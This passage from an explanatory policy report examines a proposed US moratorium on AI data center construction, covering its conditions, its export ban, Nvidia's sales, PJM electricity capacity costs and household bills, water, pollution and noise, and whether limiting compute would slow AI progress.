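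**Climate and environment.** A data center must not worsen the threat of climate change or harm the environment. The bill sets no threshold for harm, and no large building could literally meet that standard, since making its concrete and steel releases carbon dioxide. American environmental law mostly uses limits and permits that let a factory pollute up to a certain amount. In 2025, Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and John Fetterman proposed a fee on data centers whose electricity is too carbon-intensive. A fee would discourage emissions, but a rich company could pay it and keep emitting.

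**Local consent.** Affected communities must have the power to approve or reject a project. Congress can't order a town council to hold a vote, but it could forbid a developer to build without the council's written consent. It is harder to decide which communities are affected. After opposition in Memphis, a developer moved one project across the state line into Mississippi, where it affected people who share the same air and water, according to AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*. A natural reading of the bill would give Memphis a say on the new site too.

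The House and the Trump administration, by contrast, have tried to limit state and local power over AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have halted state and local AI regulation. That provision would also have prevented local limits on AI data centers, according to *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability*, a report from the Democratic-leaning advocacy group Center for American Progress Action. The Senate removed the provision. In March 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress to speed up permits for data centers and curtail states' authority to regulate AI, ArcaMax reported.

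**Subsidies.** No government may subsidize the construction, upgrading or operation of an AI data center built after the freeze. This rule is simple to write, since Congress could forbid developers to accept state tax breaks even if it cannot forbid states to offer them. Congress would still have to define a subsidy. A sales tax exemption for servers clearly is one, but an equipment tax deduction open to any business probably isn't.

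**Union jobs.** Each site must create union jobs, pay prevailing wages, and use registered apprenticeships and project labor agreements (union contracts that cover everyone on a building site). Congress already requires prevailing wages on federal construction under a 1931 law, and the 2022 climate law gives larger tax credits to energy projects that pay them and train apprentices. But federal labor law leaves the choice of a union to the workers, so the permanent technicians in a finished data center may vote against one.

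### Why Congress could end the freeze without meeting any condition

Even if Congress enacted everything on the list, the freeze would continue until a law expressly ended it. The bill lets Congress pass the required laws in stages. For example, it could create an approval agency in 2027 and pass the jobs and electricity laws in 2029, with the clause ending the freeze in the last of them. No agency or court would certify that the conditions had been met, and a state that met them all through its own law would still be subject to the freeze.

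A later Congress could also ignore the list. The Supreme Court said in 1810, and again in 2012, that Congress may repeal or change any statute an earlier Congress passed. A one-sentence repeal of the Moratorium Act in a spending bill would end the freeze as soon as the president signed the bill. So would a law that met only half the conditions and declared the freeze over, because courts apply the later statute when two conflict.

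The conditions do not legally bind Congress, but they could still influence when it lifts the freeze. Developers currently need nothing from Congress to build. Under the freeze, they would need it to pass a new law, which takes a majority in the House, usually 60 of 100 senators, and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. A group of 41 senators could refuse to lift the freeze until they got an approval agency or a wealth fund. Without such a group, the conditions only state what the sponsors want.

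### The dispute over an open-ended freeze

Supporters see the freeze as designed to create that leverage. Ocasio-Cortez blames AI's harms on the lack of federal law. The argument is that companies with billions of dollars waiting to be spent would ask for AI laws instead of lobbying against them.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, recommends a "time-bound" national moratorium, during which towns, states and utility commissions could write their own rules. It lists the Sanders bill as a strong example, although the bill has no time limit. The institute also wants any federal rules to leave states free to adopt stricter ones, which the bill does not guarantee.

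Critics call the moratorium an indefinite ban. The news item *Sanders and AOC Propose Federal Moratorium on New Data Center Construction* warns that the wait could be very long because Congress legislates so slowly on technology. Thompson and Richesin think the bill's broad scope and vague plan "suggest theatrics". TBPN Digest's *Sanders and AOC introduce bill to halt all new data center construction* (2026), a summary from a technology talk show, says the requirements can't be met without coordination between countries.

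Congress's record supports the critics. Legis1 counted 145 AI-related bills introduced in Congress by about the middle of 2026, of which one had passed. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list from August, also has only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. The defense authorization act for 2026 also contained rules on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. And only a percent or two of all bills become law in a typical Congress, so one in 145 is less unusual than it sounds. But neither law comes close to covering the list in the Moratorium Act, and as of August no broad federal framework for AI had got out of committee, according to The Sentinel's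 *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* (2026).

Supporters reply that the record comes from a Congress under no pressure. Some pressure had built up by September, when McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate but no quick path to a law. A freeze would add much more, but companies that want to build would push for repeal, which would burden them far less than a new licensing agency, a wealth tax and a union contract. People who oppose data centers outright would have no reason to bargain, since the freeze would already give them what they want.

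Two older freezes suggest what could happen to a data center moratorium. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. The ban was still in force almost half a century later, and the country still had no permanent disposal site. From the early 1980s Congress used clauses in its yearly spending bills to block new oil drilling off most of the American coast, and it let the ban lapse in 2008 after gasoline passed $4 a gallon. Neither freeze produced the kind of bargain Sanders has in mind. California's ban is an imperfect comparison because the state could not build the waste site itself, whereas Congress could meet the conditions it set for ending a data center moratorium.

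If the freeze ended after two years unless Congress renewed it, supporters would have to find the votes to keep it, while the industry could wait for it to lapse. The sponsors presumably left out an expiry date for that reason. Without one, developers, workers and investors can't tell from the bill when building would resume.

### How the export ban would work

Section 4 of the bill would take effect on the same day as the freeze. It orders the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit shipments of computing hardware that meet all of these tests:

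1. **Hardware.** The item is a semiconductor, an integrated circuit or any product that contains one, including computers, networking equipment and data storage. That covers a laptop or a washing machine as well as an AI chip.
2. **Use.** The buyer will use it in an AI data center, or otherwise to train or deploy AI models "at scale". The washing machine drops out here.
3. **Destination.** The item is going to a country, or to any person in a country, without laws "comparable" to those that would end the freeze at home.

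The ban covers exports from the United States, shipments from one foreign country to another, and changes of user or use within a foreign country. If a cloud company in Malaysia bought servers for film animation and sold them to another company there that trains AI models, the ban would cover the resale. *Section by Section* describes the ban as limited to "US-origin advanced AI chips and computing hardware", but the bill has no such limit. The Commerce Department would probably add one, since it normally controls foreign-made goods only if they contain American parts or depend on American technology.

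Section 4 uses the term "AI data center" without defining it, because the bill's definition applies only "in this section", meaning section 3. A court would probably apply the same definition there. A more serious gap is that the export ban has no exception for repairs. An American owner could probably replace a burnt-out chip under the freeze, but an owner in London could not import one from the United States. The ban also applies regardless of who owns the foreign site, so Microsoft could not ship servers to its own data centers in Ireland.

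The export ban would also outlast the freeze. The termination clause would end "the moratorium under this subsection", meaning the halt to construction, but section 4, which contains the export ban, has no end date or termination rule. After construction resumed in the United States, American companies would still be unable to sell AI hardware to a country that had not adopted laws like the new American ones.

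### Which countries could qualify on the first day

The bill compares foreign laws with "the laws described in section 3(b)(1)", but the United States would not have enacted those laws when the ban began, so the Commerce Department would have only the description to use. A country would need laws in force that provide for approval of AI products before release, prevent displacement, share the companies' wealth, and protect consumers' bills, the climate, local consent and union labor. Probably no country has all of these, so on a literal reading the ban would begin as a worldwide embargo on AI hardware, covering even Canada, Japan and Britain.

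Commerce could soften the export ban by interpreting "comparable" loosely. The European Union would then have a reasonable case for qualifying. Its AI Act will require companies to assess high-risk systems before selling them, though mostly through self-assessment, and several member states have strong unions and strict environmental rules. But the AI Act does not share out AI companies' wealth or give towns a veto over data centers.

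China may come closer than any American ally to meeting the condition on approval before release. Since 2023 it has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. It would fail the conditions on independent unions and local consent, and separate American controls would still restrict its purchases of advanced chips. But the sponsors probably didn't intend a test that rates China above Japan on AI safety law. The bill doesn't say how Commerce should weigh the conditions against each other, and it provides no waiver for allies.

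### The sales at stake

Sales figures from Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, are the best public indication of what the ban would cost. Its latest full quarterly filing reports revenue of $96.2 billion for the three months to 26 July 2026, 38 percent of it from customers with headquarters outside the United States.

| Customer's headquarters | February–April 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
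| United States | $63.8 billion | $60.1 billion |
| Taiwan | $12.0 billion | $27.0 billion |
| China, including Hong Kong | $4.6 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Elsewhere | $1.3 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Total | $81.6 billion | $96.2 billion |

The foreign share rose from 22 to 38 percent in three months, and Taiwan accounted for nearly all of the rise. The location of the world's data centers cannot have shifted that fast. Taiwanese manufacturers buy chips, build them into servers and sell the servers on, often to American cloud companies, so a chip sold to Taiwan may well end up in Texas. Conversely, when Google or Microsoft buys chips for a data center in Finland or Japan, the sale counts as American. Nvidia warns that the final customer and the shipping address may be in a different place from the direct customer's headquarters. The $36 billion of foreign sales could therefore be well above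 or below the amount that the ban would block.

The distinction might hardly matter to Nvidia, because the freeze would close most of its home market at the same time. In the quarter to 25 October, data center products brought in $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue, a rate of more than $400 billion a year. Nearly all of that would be at risk, apart from replacement parts and sales for ordinary computing. Nvidia had also committed to buying $390 billion of future supplies, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), though it can cancel or reschedule some of those orders.

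The October results don't yet include a breakdown by country. On 4 December Nvidia told regulators that its full filing for the quarter would be late and that it was re-examining whether certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan had complied with American rules (*Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan*, Second Order by TKN, 2026). It also withdrew its earlier conclusions about the internal controls behind its recent financial reports, including the July one, so the figures above should be read with a little more caution than usual. If Nvidia has to re-check where its own controlled chips went, Commerce would find it hard to police every AI server in the world by its final use.

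### Whether foreign chipmakers would fill the gap

*Section by Section* says the ban is meant to promote "global AI safety coordination". It also has the more immediate purpose of stopping companies from moving their projects abroad. Under section 4, a developer who gave up on building in Ohio could not fill a building in Ontario with Nvidia chips unless Canada had passed comparable laws, which would give Canada a reason to pass them. TBPN Digest overlooks this when it predicts that a moratorium would push investment to countries such as Canada and Australia, and complains that the bill omits any diplomatic element. The complaint is fair in one respect, because the American freeze would start whether or not any other country followed.

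One objection is that foreign chipmakers would take the customers that American ones had to turn away, and China offers a partial test. As Washington tightened its controls and Beijing encouraged companies to buy Chinese chips, Chinese customers' share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 19 percent to 9 percent in the year to January 2026, according to *Segment Information*, a table of the company's annual figures. Nvidia's forecast for the following winter assumed no sales of data center computing products to China. Huawei and other Chinese makers have filled part of the gap, with chips that are generally less capable and harder to produce in quantity.

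A worldwide ban would give them many more potential customers. It would also give them access to more factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of Nvidia's advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory. Without Nvidia's orders, these manufacturers would have spare capacity and seek work from designers in other countries. The Commerce Department could try to prevent this by extending the ban to any chip made with American tools or software, as it did against Huawei in 2020. But that would need the cooperation of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, just after the United States had cut all three off from AI hardware.

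Designing a competitive chip and the software developers need to use it takes years, so the ban would probably hold back construction abroad for a while and then become less effective. That might be enough for a two-year pause, but the freeze the ban is meant to protect has no end date.

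## Electricity bills, water and neighbors: the local case for a halt

Higher electricity bills affect people over a wider area than the other local harms that Frank Pallone, Chellie Pingree and the environmental groups object to. A data center in Virginia can raise bills in New Jersey, while noise fades within a mile or so.

Data centers used about 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in the United States in 2023, or 4.4 percent of the national total, according to a 2024 estimate by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), a research center of the Energy Department. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what 95,000 homes use in a year. The laboratory expected data centers to use between 325 and 580 terawatt-hours by 2028. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how many of the proposed sites developers will build. Households are already paying for that uncertainty.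 These figures, like most of those below, cover all data centers, not only the AI data centers that the Moratorium Act would cover.

### How a data center can raise other people's bills

An electricity bill covers the cost of power, of the wires that carry it, and of keeping enough power plants ready for the hottest and coldest days. A new data center can raise all three costs.

In much of the eastern United States, the grid operator runs a capacity market, an auction that pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. The operator forecasts the peak, adds a margin for breakdowns, and accepts offers from the cheapest upward until it has enough capacity. Every accepted plant receives the same price, roughly that of the highest offer accepted. If data centers raise the forecast, the operator pays more for all of its capacity, including old plants that cost no more to run than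 before, and utilities pass the increase on to their customers. Because the auction relies on forecast demand, customers can end up paying for data centers that have not been built.

Grid equipment is paid for differently. A developer generally pays for equipment that serves only its own site, but a large new customer may also require upgrades deeper in the network. Regulators usually treat those upgrades as benefiting everyone, so the utility recovers the money from all its customers over several decades, with a profit. If an upgrade costs $500 million and adds $50 million a year to the charges of a utility with two million customers, that comes to about $2 a month each. The data center's own payments will cover a good part of the cost if it buys as much power as it promised, but the other customers will pay nearly all of it if the data center closes early or never opens.

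The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, estimated in 2025 that ratepayers in seven states would pay more than $4 billion to connect data centers to the transmission grid, counting only projects from 2024. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate power markets, has issued an order on large customers, but consumer advocates in five states complained in July 2026 that it left open who pays for network upgrades (Howland 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

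Data centers can also raise the price of the power itself. A grid operator meets demand hour by hour, starting with the cheapest plants, and the most expensive plant it needs sets the price for everyone. Because data centers run day and night, the operator needs costly plants more often. Data centers also increase demand for natural gas, which raises fuel costs for other power plants. This effect is the hardest to measure because weather and gas exports also affect these prices.

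### From a forecast to a household bill in PJM

PJM Interconnection runs the grid for more than 67 million people in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. Its territory includes northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. For the year that began in June 2024, PJM paid power plants $28.92 per megawatt per day to be available, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). A year later it paid more than nine times as much, and the price has stayed high since.

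| Year of delivery (June to May) | Data center demand in the forecast | Capacity price per megawatt-day |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | 7,927 MW | $269.92 |
| 2026–27 | 11,993 MW | $329.17 |
| 2027–28 | 17,071 MW | $333.44 |
| 2028–29 | 21,470 MW | $325.00 |

The demand figures come from *Market Monitor Report* (2026), a presentation by Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that watches PJM's markets for abuses and design flaws.

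PJM's July 2026 auction, which bought capacity for the year starting in June 2028, shows how the demand forecast affects bills. The forecast included about 4,400 MW more data center demand than the previous one. Total forecast demand rose by only about 2,000 MW, so PJM apparently expected everyone else to use slightly less at the peak. Power companies added very little in response, with new plants and improvements to old ones supplying just 525 MW of the capacity PJM bought, according to PJM (2026).

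PJM bought 138,318 MW but fell 6,831 MW short of the amount needed to meet its reliability standard. The price reached $325 per megawatt-day, the most FERC allowed. At that price, one megawatt costs $118,625 a year and the whole purchase costs $16.4 billion.

Monitoring Analytics estimated that the auction would have cost $6.3 billion less if the forecast had included no existing or planned data centers. By that estimate, data centers accounted for 38 percent of the charges. The monitor puts their effect over the last four auctions at $29.4 billion, or 46 percent.

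If all the data centers in the forecast opened on time and paid the auction price for their combined 21,470 MW, they would pay about $2.5 billion of the $6.3 billion. Other customers would pay the remaining $3.8 billion because data centers had pushed up the price. If few of the new sites opened, other customers would pay most of the $6.3 billion.

PJM delivers roughly 820 million megawatt-hours a year, so $3.8 billion to $6.3 billion works out to $4.60 to $7.70 per megawatt-hour. An average home uses about 875 kilowatt-hours a month and would pay an extra $4 to $7 a month. Many households would pay less because, as PJM points out, utilities that own power plants or have long-term contracts are not fully exposed to the auction price.

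Households are already paying more than that. In the first half of 2026, capacity costs due to data centers raised the wholesale cost of a megawatt-hour from $103.40 to $114.50, according to the monitor. That comes to about $10 a month for the same average home. *Real Solutions Rising Bills*, by the campaign group Consumers for Better Grid, puts the increase in June 2025 at $16 to $20 a month for all capacity costs. The two figures are roughly consistent, because data centers accounted for a little over half of capacity costs in early 2026.

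The effect on today's bills is larger because the earliest auctions were the most affected. Subtracting the monitor's estimates for the last two auctions from its total leaves about $16.6 billion for the first two. PJM has capped the price since the second auction, and the cap lowered that auction's cost by $3.2 billion, according to Utility Dive, a trade news site. Once the price reaches the cap, adding data centers to the forecast increases the capacity shortage instead of the price.

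The $10 leaves out whatever data centers add to the cost of power itself and of transmission. Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that customers are paying for those effects too, but the monitor has not quantified them. They could be substantial, since the price of power itself accounted for $23 of the increase of about $38 per megawatt-hour in the total wholesale cost between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Capacity accounted for $13 and transmission for $1.

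Data centers probably caused only a small part of the $23, though. Electricity use in PJM grew by just 2.5 percent over the year. The power itself cost $155 per megawatt-hour in January 2026 and between $40 and $48 in each month from March to June, which suggests winter weather and gas prices caused most of the $23.

Consumers for a Better Grid also blames PJM and the owners of power plants. It says PJM has added far less new generation, relative to demand, than other grids, in some years only a sixth as much. That criticism is compatible with the monitor's estimates. Data centers raised the price so much because supply barely grew, and a halt to construction would address only demand.

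### Why other researchers found that growth lowered rates

LBNL and the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, appeared to reach the opposite conclusion in a 2025 journal article. They compared changes in state electricity prices from 2019 to 2024 with possible causes such as gas prices, wildfires, rooftop solar and demand growth. Prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster, and an extra 10 percent of growth was associated with a price about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. In North Dakota, where data centers helped push demand up by almost 40 percent, the average price fell by around 3 cents per kilowatt-hour after inflation.

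A data center can raise or lower the average cost of electricity because many of a utility's costs do not depend on how much it sells. For example, a utility might spend $1 billion a year on plants and wires and sell 10 million megawatt-hours, for an average cost of $100 each. A data center then buys another million. If the utility can serve it with existing plants and wires, the average falls to about $91 for everyone. If it has to spend another $200 million a year on new plants and lines, the average rises to about $109. In this example, the data center lowers the average as long as serving it costs less than $100 per additional megawatt-hour.

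That condition was easier to meet when utilities had spare plants and power lines, as many did after more than a decade of flat demand. The example also assumes that the utility owns its plants and that regulators limit its charges to what those plants cost. In PJM's auction, by contrast, extra demand raises the payment to every existing plant, so other customers can end up paying more even if the data center covers the full cost of serving it.

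LBNL's updated report, *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (July 2026), has data through 2025. After inflation, the average national price rose 2.6 percent from 2024 to 2025. It was 3 percent higher than in 2019 but 6 percent lower than in 2010, according to Utility Dive (2026). The largest increases since 2019 were in California, at more than 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, and in Maine, at more than 4 cents. LBNL attributes much of California's increase to spending on the grid, particularly to prevent wildfires. Maine had storm damage, payments to community solar subscribers and expensive gas. LBNL also found that falling sales had made price increases worse in California, New York and New England, as one would expect when utilities spread fixed costs over fewer sales.

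New Jersey and Maryland, both in PJM, are among the states where prices rose by more than 2 cents. Virginia is not, although it has more data centers than either. Its largest utility owns many power plants, so it earns back part of what it pays in the auction, whereas utilities in New Jersey and Maryland mostly buy their customers' power on the market. The households that lose most from data centers may therefore live in states with fewer of them.

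Charles River Associates, another consulting firm, likewise found that data centers had generally not raised retail rates, except in parts of PJM. The studies therefore largely agree about areas outside PJM.

The national studies have two weaknesses as a defense of data centers. First, the average price across all customers can fall simply because large customers, who pay lower rates, make up more of the sales, even if household rates don't fall. Residential rates rose 33 percent between 2019 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation, compared with 26 percent for commercial customers and 27 percent for industrial ones. Second, past prices may be a poor guide to future ones. PJM's higher capacity prices reached bills only in June 2025, so even the updated data include just seven months of them.

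In 2024, research staff for Virginia's legislature found that the state's existing rates divided costs fairly between data centers and other customers. But they estimated that rising demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation, mainly because utilities would have to build or buy so much new supply.

National averages understate how much even $10 a month matters to some households. A third of households with incomes under $50,000 spend at least 5 percent of their income on electricity, according to LBNL. The share of income spent on electricity is still near its record low, but it has risen since 2023, most of all for the poorest fifth.

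### What a national halt would do to bills

A halt could remove much of the cost that data centers add in PJM, because most of it comes from data centers that have not been built. PJM's market monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the December 2025 auction's cost to data centers, including about $6.2 billion for unbuilt ones, according to Utility Dive. If Congress stopped those projects, PJM could take most of them out of its next forecast.

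Households would wait years to notice a freeze's effect on their bills. The auctions PJM has already held fix capacity prices through May 2029. It scheduled the next one, which covers the year to May 2030, for December 2026, a month before the new Congress takes office. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* that in November, state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor urged PJM to postpone it until data centers were out of the forecast, warning that customers could otherwise pay billions of dollars unnecessarily. If PJM kept to its schedule and its forecast, a freeze enacted in 2027 could not lower the main capacity price until June 2030.

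PJM also holds smaller auctions closer to each delivery year, where it can sell back capacity it no longer needs. A freeze might return some money to customers that way, but only if it lowered the demand forecast by more than PJM's shortfall in the main auction for that year. PJM bought about 6,500 MW too little in one of its last two main auctions and 6,800 MW too little in the other.

The same shortage would delay a fall in the price at later auctions. Removing the first several thousand megawatts of data centers from the forecast would mostly bring PJM's reserves back toward their target, and only further cuts would move the price far below the limit. Customers would get a lower risk of blackouts before they got cheaper power, which is a real benefit but not the one most supporters of a halt have promised.

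The price of power itself could respond sooner, since it changes every hour. The effect would probably be small, because existing data centers would keep running and demand would only grow more slowly. Many utilities also buy power for households a year or more ahead, which would delay any effect on bills.

A halt would not undo what utilities have already spent on power lines. Utilities asked regulators for $18 billion in rate increases in 2025, and in recent years regulators have approved about 64 percent of the money requested. Where a utility has already built a line for a data center, a freeze could raise bills, because the half-finished site would buy no power and other customers would have to pay for the line. A contract requiring the developer to pay anyway would prevent this, unless the developer went bankrupt or a court released it from the contract because of the new law.

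Outside PJM the case is weaker. A national moratorium would apply even where utilities have capacity to spare and a new data center would share the fixed costs with other customers. It would also apply where spare capacity is running out, and there it could prevent the kind of increase that PJM has had.

PJM itself has proposed a way to get much of the saving without stopping construction. *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable* (Chilsen, 2026) describes the plan, which PJM sent to FERC in August. New customers of 50 MW or more that did not secure their own capacity would no longer count toward the demand in the auction. In return, from June 2027 PJM could cut their power during heat waves and cold snaps before it turned to other emergency measures. Chilsen works for the Citizens Utility Board, an Illinois consumer group that pressed for the change and is normally critical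 of PJM. One gap in the plan is that data centers could be paid for the interruptions, and each state would have to decide who bears that cost. The November appeal to postpone the auction also suggests that PJM had not yet taken the data centers out of the auction's demand forecast.

### What the industry offers

Technology companies say they can cover their own costs, and that a big customer with steady demand makes the grid cheaper for everyone. On 4 March 2026 Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centers.

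The companies have a good case on the cost of power lines. Utilities and regulators have begun to write contracts that make large customers pay for the capacity they reserve. Since 2025, for example, a utility in Ohio has required new data centers to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Requests for connections there then fell from about 30,000 MW to 13,000 MW. Many of those requests had evidently been speculative, and similar requests elsewhere may be inflating the demand forecasts that other customers' bills depend on.

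The pledge is much harder to keep for capacity, and Bowring says PJM's current rules make it impossible. When data centers and households buy capacity in the same auction, they pay the same price, so a company that pays its share doesn't protect households from the increase it helped cause. Bowring wants data centers to contract for their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts. Developers who did either would add little or nothing to other customers' capacity costs, and those who did neither would at least not be bidding against them. Several bills in Congress are meant to achieve the same result.

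### Water

Many data centers cool their equipment by evaporating water, which the town then can't treat and reuse. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons on site in 2023. That is less than half of the roughly 39 billion gallons that the country's public water systems supply in a day.

Power plants used far more water, about 211 billion gallons, to generate the data centers' electricity. That figure includes evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs. The water often comes from a different river basin, and the amount depends heavily on how a region generates its electricity. A gas plant needs much less than a coal or nuclear plant, and wind turbines need almost none.

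Data centers can use a large share of a small town's water even if their national total is small. In The Dalles, a city of about 16,000 people in Oregon, Google's data centers used 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's water use. The public learned this only after the city had spent more than a year in court trying to keep the figures from a newspaper. But in Virginia, the legislature's researchers found that most data centers used about as much water as a large office building, or less.

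Much of the difference in water use comes from the design of the cooling system. An operator can circulate the same liquid in a closed loop and cool it with fans or chillers, which saves nearly all the water but uses more electricity. This is usually worthwhile in a dry place with a strong grid. A town can require closed-loop cooling as a condition of approval, which is a more targeted way to save water than a national freeze.

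### Air pollution and noise

Data centers regularly test their backup generators, most of which burn diesel and emit harmful exhaust. But they run for only a few hours in a typical year. Virginia's researchers found that the generators produced less than 4 percent of northern Virginia's nitrogen oxide emissions, even though data centers are densely clustered there.

Sites that generate their own power day and night are a bigger concern. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI could not get enough grid power quickly for its Colossus data center, so it brought in gas turbines. Aerial photographs from early 2025 showed as many as 35 of them, when the company had no air permit for any. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, estimated that the turbines could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which would probably make the site the city's largest industrial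 source. Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form smog. The county later permitted 15 turbines, with pollution controls.

Measurements of air quality were less clear. University of Tennessee researchers found from satellite data that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the site had risen by 79 percent since xAI arrived. Tests that the city commissioned in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but they were brief and did not measure ozone, the main component of smog. Neither result shows how much pollution residents have breathed in over a year. Memphis already had poor air, and nearby residents had good reason to object to a large new source of pollution that nobody had reviewed.

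Nationally, more of the pollution comes from the power plants that supply data centers through the grid. Researchers at the University of California, Riverside, and Caltech estimated in 2024 that the resulting illness and early deaths could cost more than $20 billion a year by around the end of the decade. The estimate depends on a forecast of demand and on models of how pollution spreads, so it could be much too high or much too low. People near the power plants may live hundreds of miles from any data center and have no say in whether a town approves one.

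Rules that make data centers supply their own power help with electricity bills but could worsen air pollution in places like Memphis. A developer in a hurry will often choose gas turbines because they are quicker to install than a nuclear plant or a long transmission line. People living nearby are then exposed to exhaust that would otherwise have been released at a distant power plant.

Noise is the most local of these harms. Cooling fans and chillers hum steadily, and sound from a single source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. A hum of 65 decibels at 100 yards, about as loud as conversation, would fall to roughly 47 at 800 yards over open ground. Low frequencies carry farther and pass through walls more easily. Virginia's researchers concluded that the noise is not usually loud enough to damage hearing and rarely breaks local limits, but that it can make life miserable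 for people who live close by because it is constant. Many noise ordinances also give little weight to low frequencies, so a data center that complies with them can still keep neighbors awake.

Towns can deal with much of the noise problem by keeping data centers away from houses and setting limits that cover low frequencies. A national freeze would protect people near proposed sites but would not help those who already live beside a data center. Because the Moratorium Act also forbids "upgrading", an owner might need legal advice before installing quieter fans.

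## Whether a halt to construction would slow AI

Sanders wants a halt mainly to gain time. At the bill's launch in March, he said a moratorium "will give us time" to understand the risks, protect working families and defend democracy, according to NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*. This would work only if fewer data centers meant less compute, less compute slowed AI, and Congress used the delay to write rules. A national halt would almost certainly reduce compute. Researchers disagree about how much that would slow AI, mainly because they disagree about whether algorithms can keep improving without more chips.

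### How much compute a halt would affect

In *AI chips*, the research group Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States since 2022, and about 10 percent in China.

The total computing power of AI chips grew 2.6 times in the latest year measured. At that pace, about 60 percent of it comes from chips less than a year old, so a freeze would quickly have a large effect. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown but cannot rule out chance.

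That is partly because the Moratorium Act would also stop construction at unfinished sites. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years. Most of the compute due within a year is therefore going into buildings that already exist or are under construction.

### A two-year freeze with and without new chips

The effect of a halt on AI would depend heavily on whether owners may replace the chips in existing sites. The bill bans "upgrading", which may or may not rule this out. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks such as writing software on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips account for much of the difference, because they have better memory and faster links to one another as well as more arithmetic power.

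The scenario makes these assumptions:

- Without a freeze, American compute and agent capacity would keep growing at those worldwide rates for two more years.
- Under the freeze, existing sites run at full power and no new ones open.
- If owners may replace chips, each site keeps the same power supply, and its compute per watt rises 1.3 times a year. OpenAI's sites improved at about that rate from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, judging by the power and chip figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).
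- Newer chips also run about 1.8 times as many agents per unit of raw compute each year (4.6 divided by 2.6), so a site's agent capacity rises about 2.3 times a year.
- If owners may not replace chips, capacity stays where it is. Software improvements are extra in every case.

| American capacity after two years, as a multiple of today's | No freeze | Freeze, chips replaced | Freeze, no replacement |
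|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | 6.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 21 | 5.3 | 1.0 |

Even if companies replaced the chips in existing data centers, the country would end up with only a quarter of the compute it would otherwise have had. But companies could still run five times as many agents as today. For someone worried about jobs, that is a serious weakness in the moratorium, because employers could replace bookkeepers with agents that run in existing data centers.

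Most sites probably could not replace their chips fast enough to keep up. OpenAI's power supply was tripling each year, so about two-thirds of its capacity was always less than a year old, and the owner of a site that can't expand would have to replace a similar share of its chips each year. Some owners could still make one large gain by upgrading old chips. Nvidia advertises that its GB300 racks run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its older H200 chips. That figure comes from a benchmark designed by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but it applies to one model at one required speed, and many sites already use chips newer than the H200.

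### Whether less compute means slower progress

Leading AI companies behave as if compute limits them. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent data center capacity from xAI, a direct competitor. Some of that capacity serves customers, so the spending does not show how much research would slow without it.

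Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a model that predicts a large effect. They measure progress by the "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of human work, that AI agents complete half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, and the number of experiments depends on compute as well. A shortage of chips therefore does damage twice, and the result is a simple rule:

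growth rate of the time horizon = *c* × growth rate of research compute

Here *c* is a constant. If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. Under OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which growth slows after about 2028, the rule implies that agents that can complete a month-long task 50% of the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

Whitfill and colleagues found some support for the rule in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. Within each family, performance rose with compute at about the same steady rate, though the gains flattened a little at the highest levels of compute. The researchers call this consistent with the theory but not decisive.

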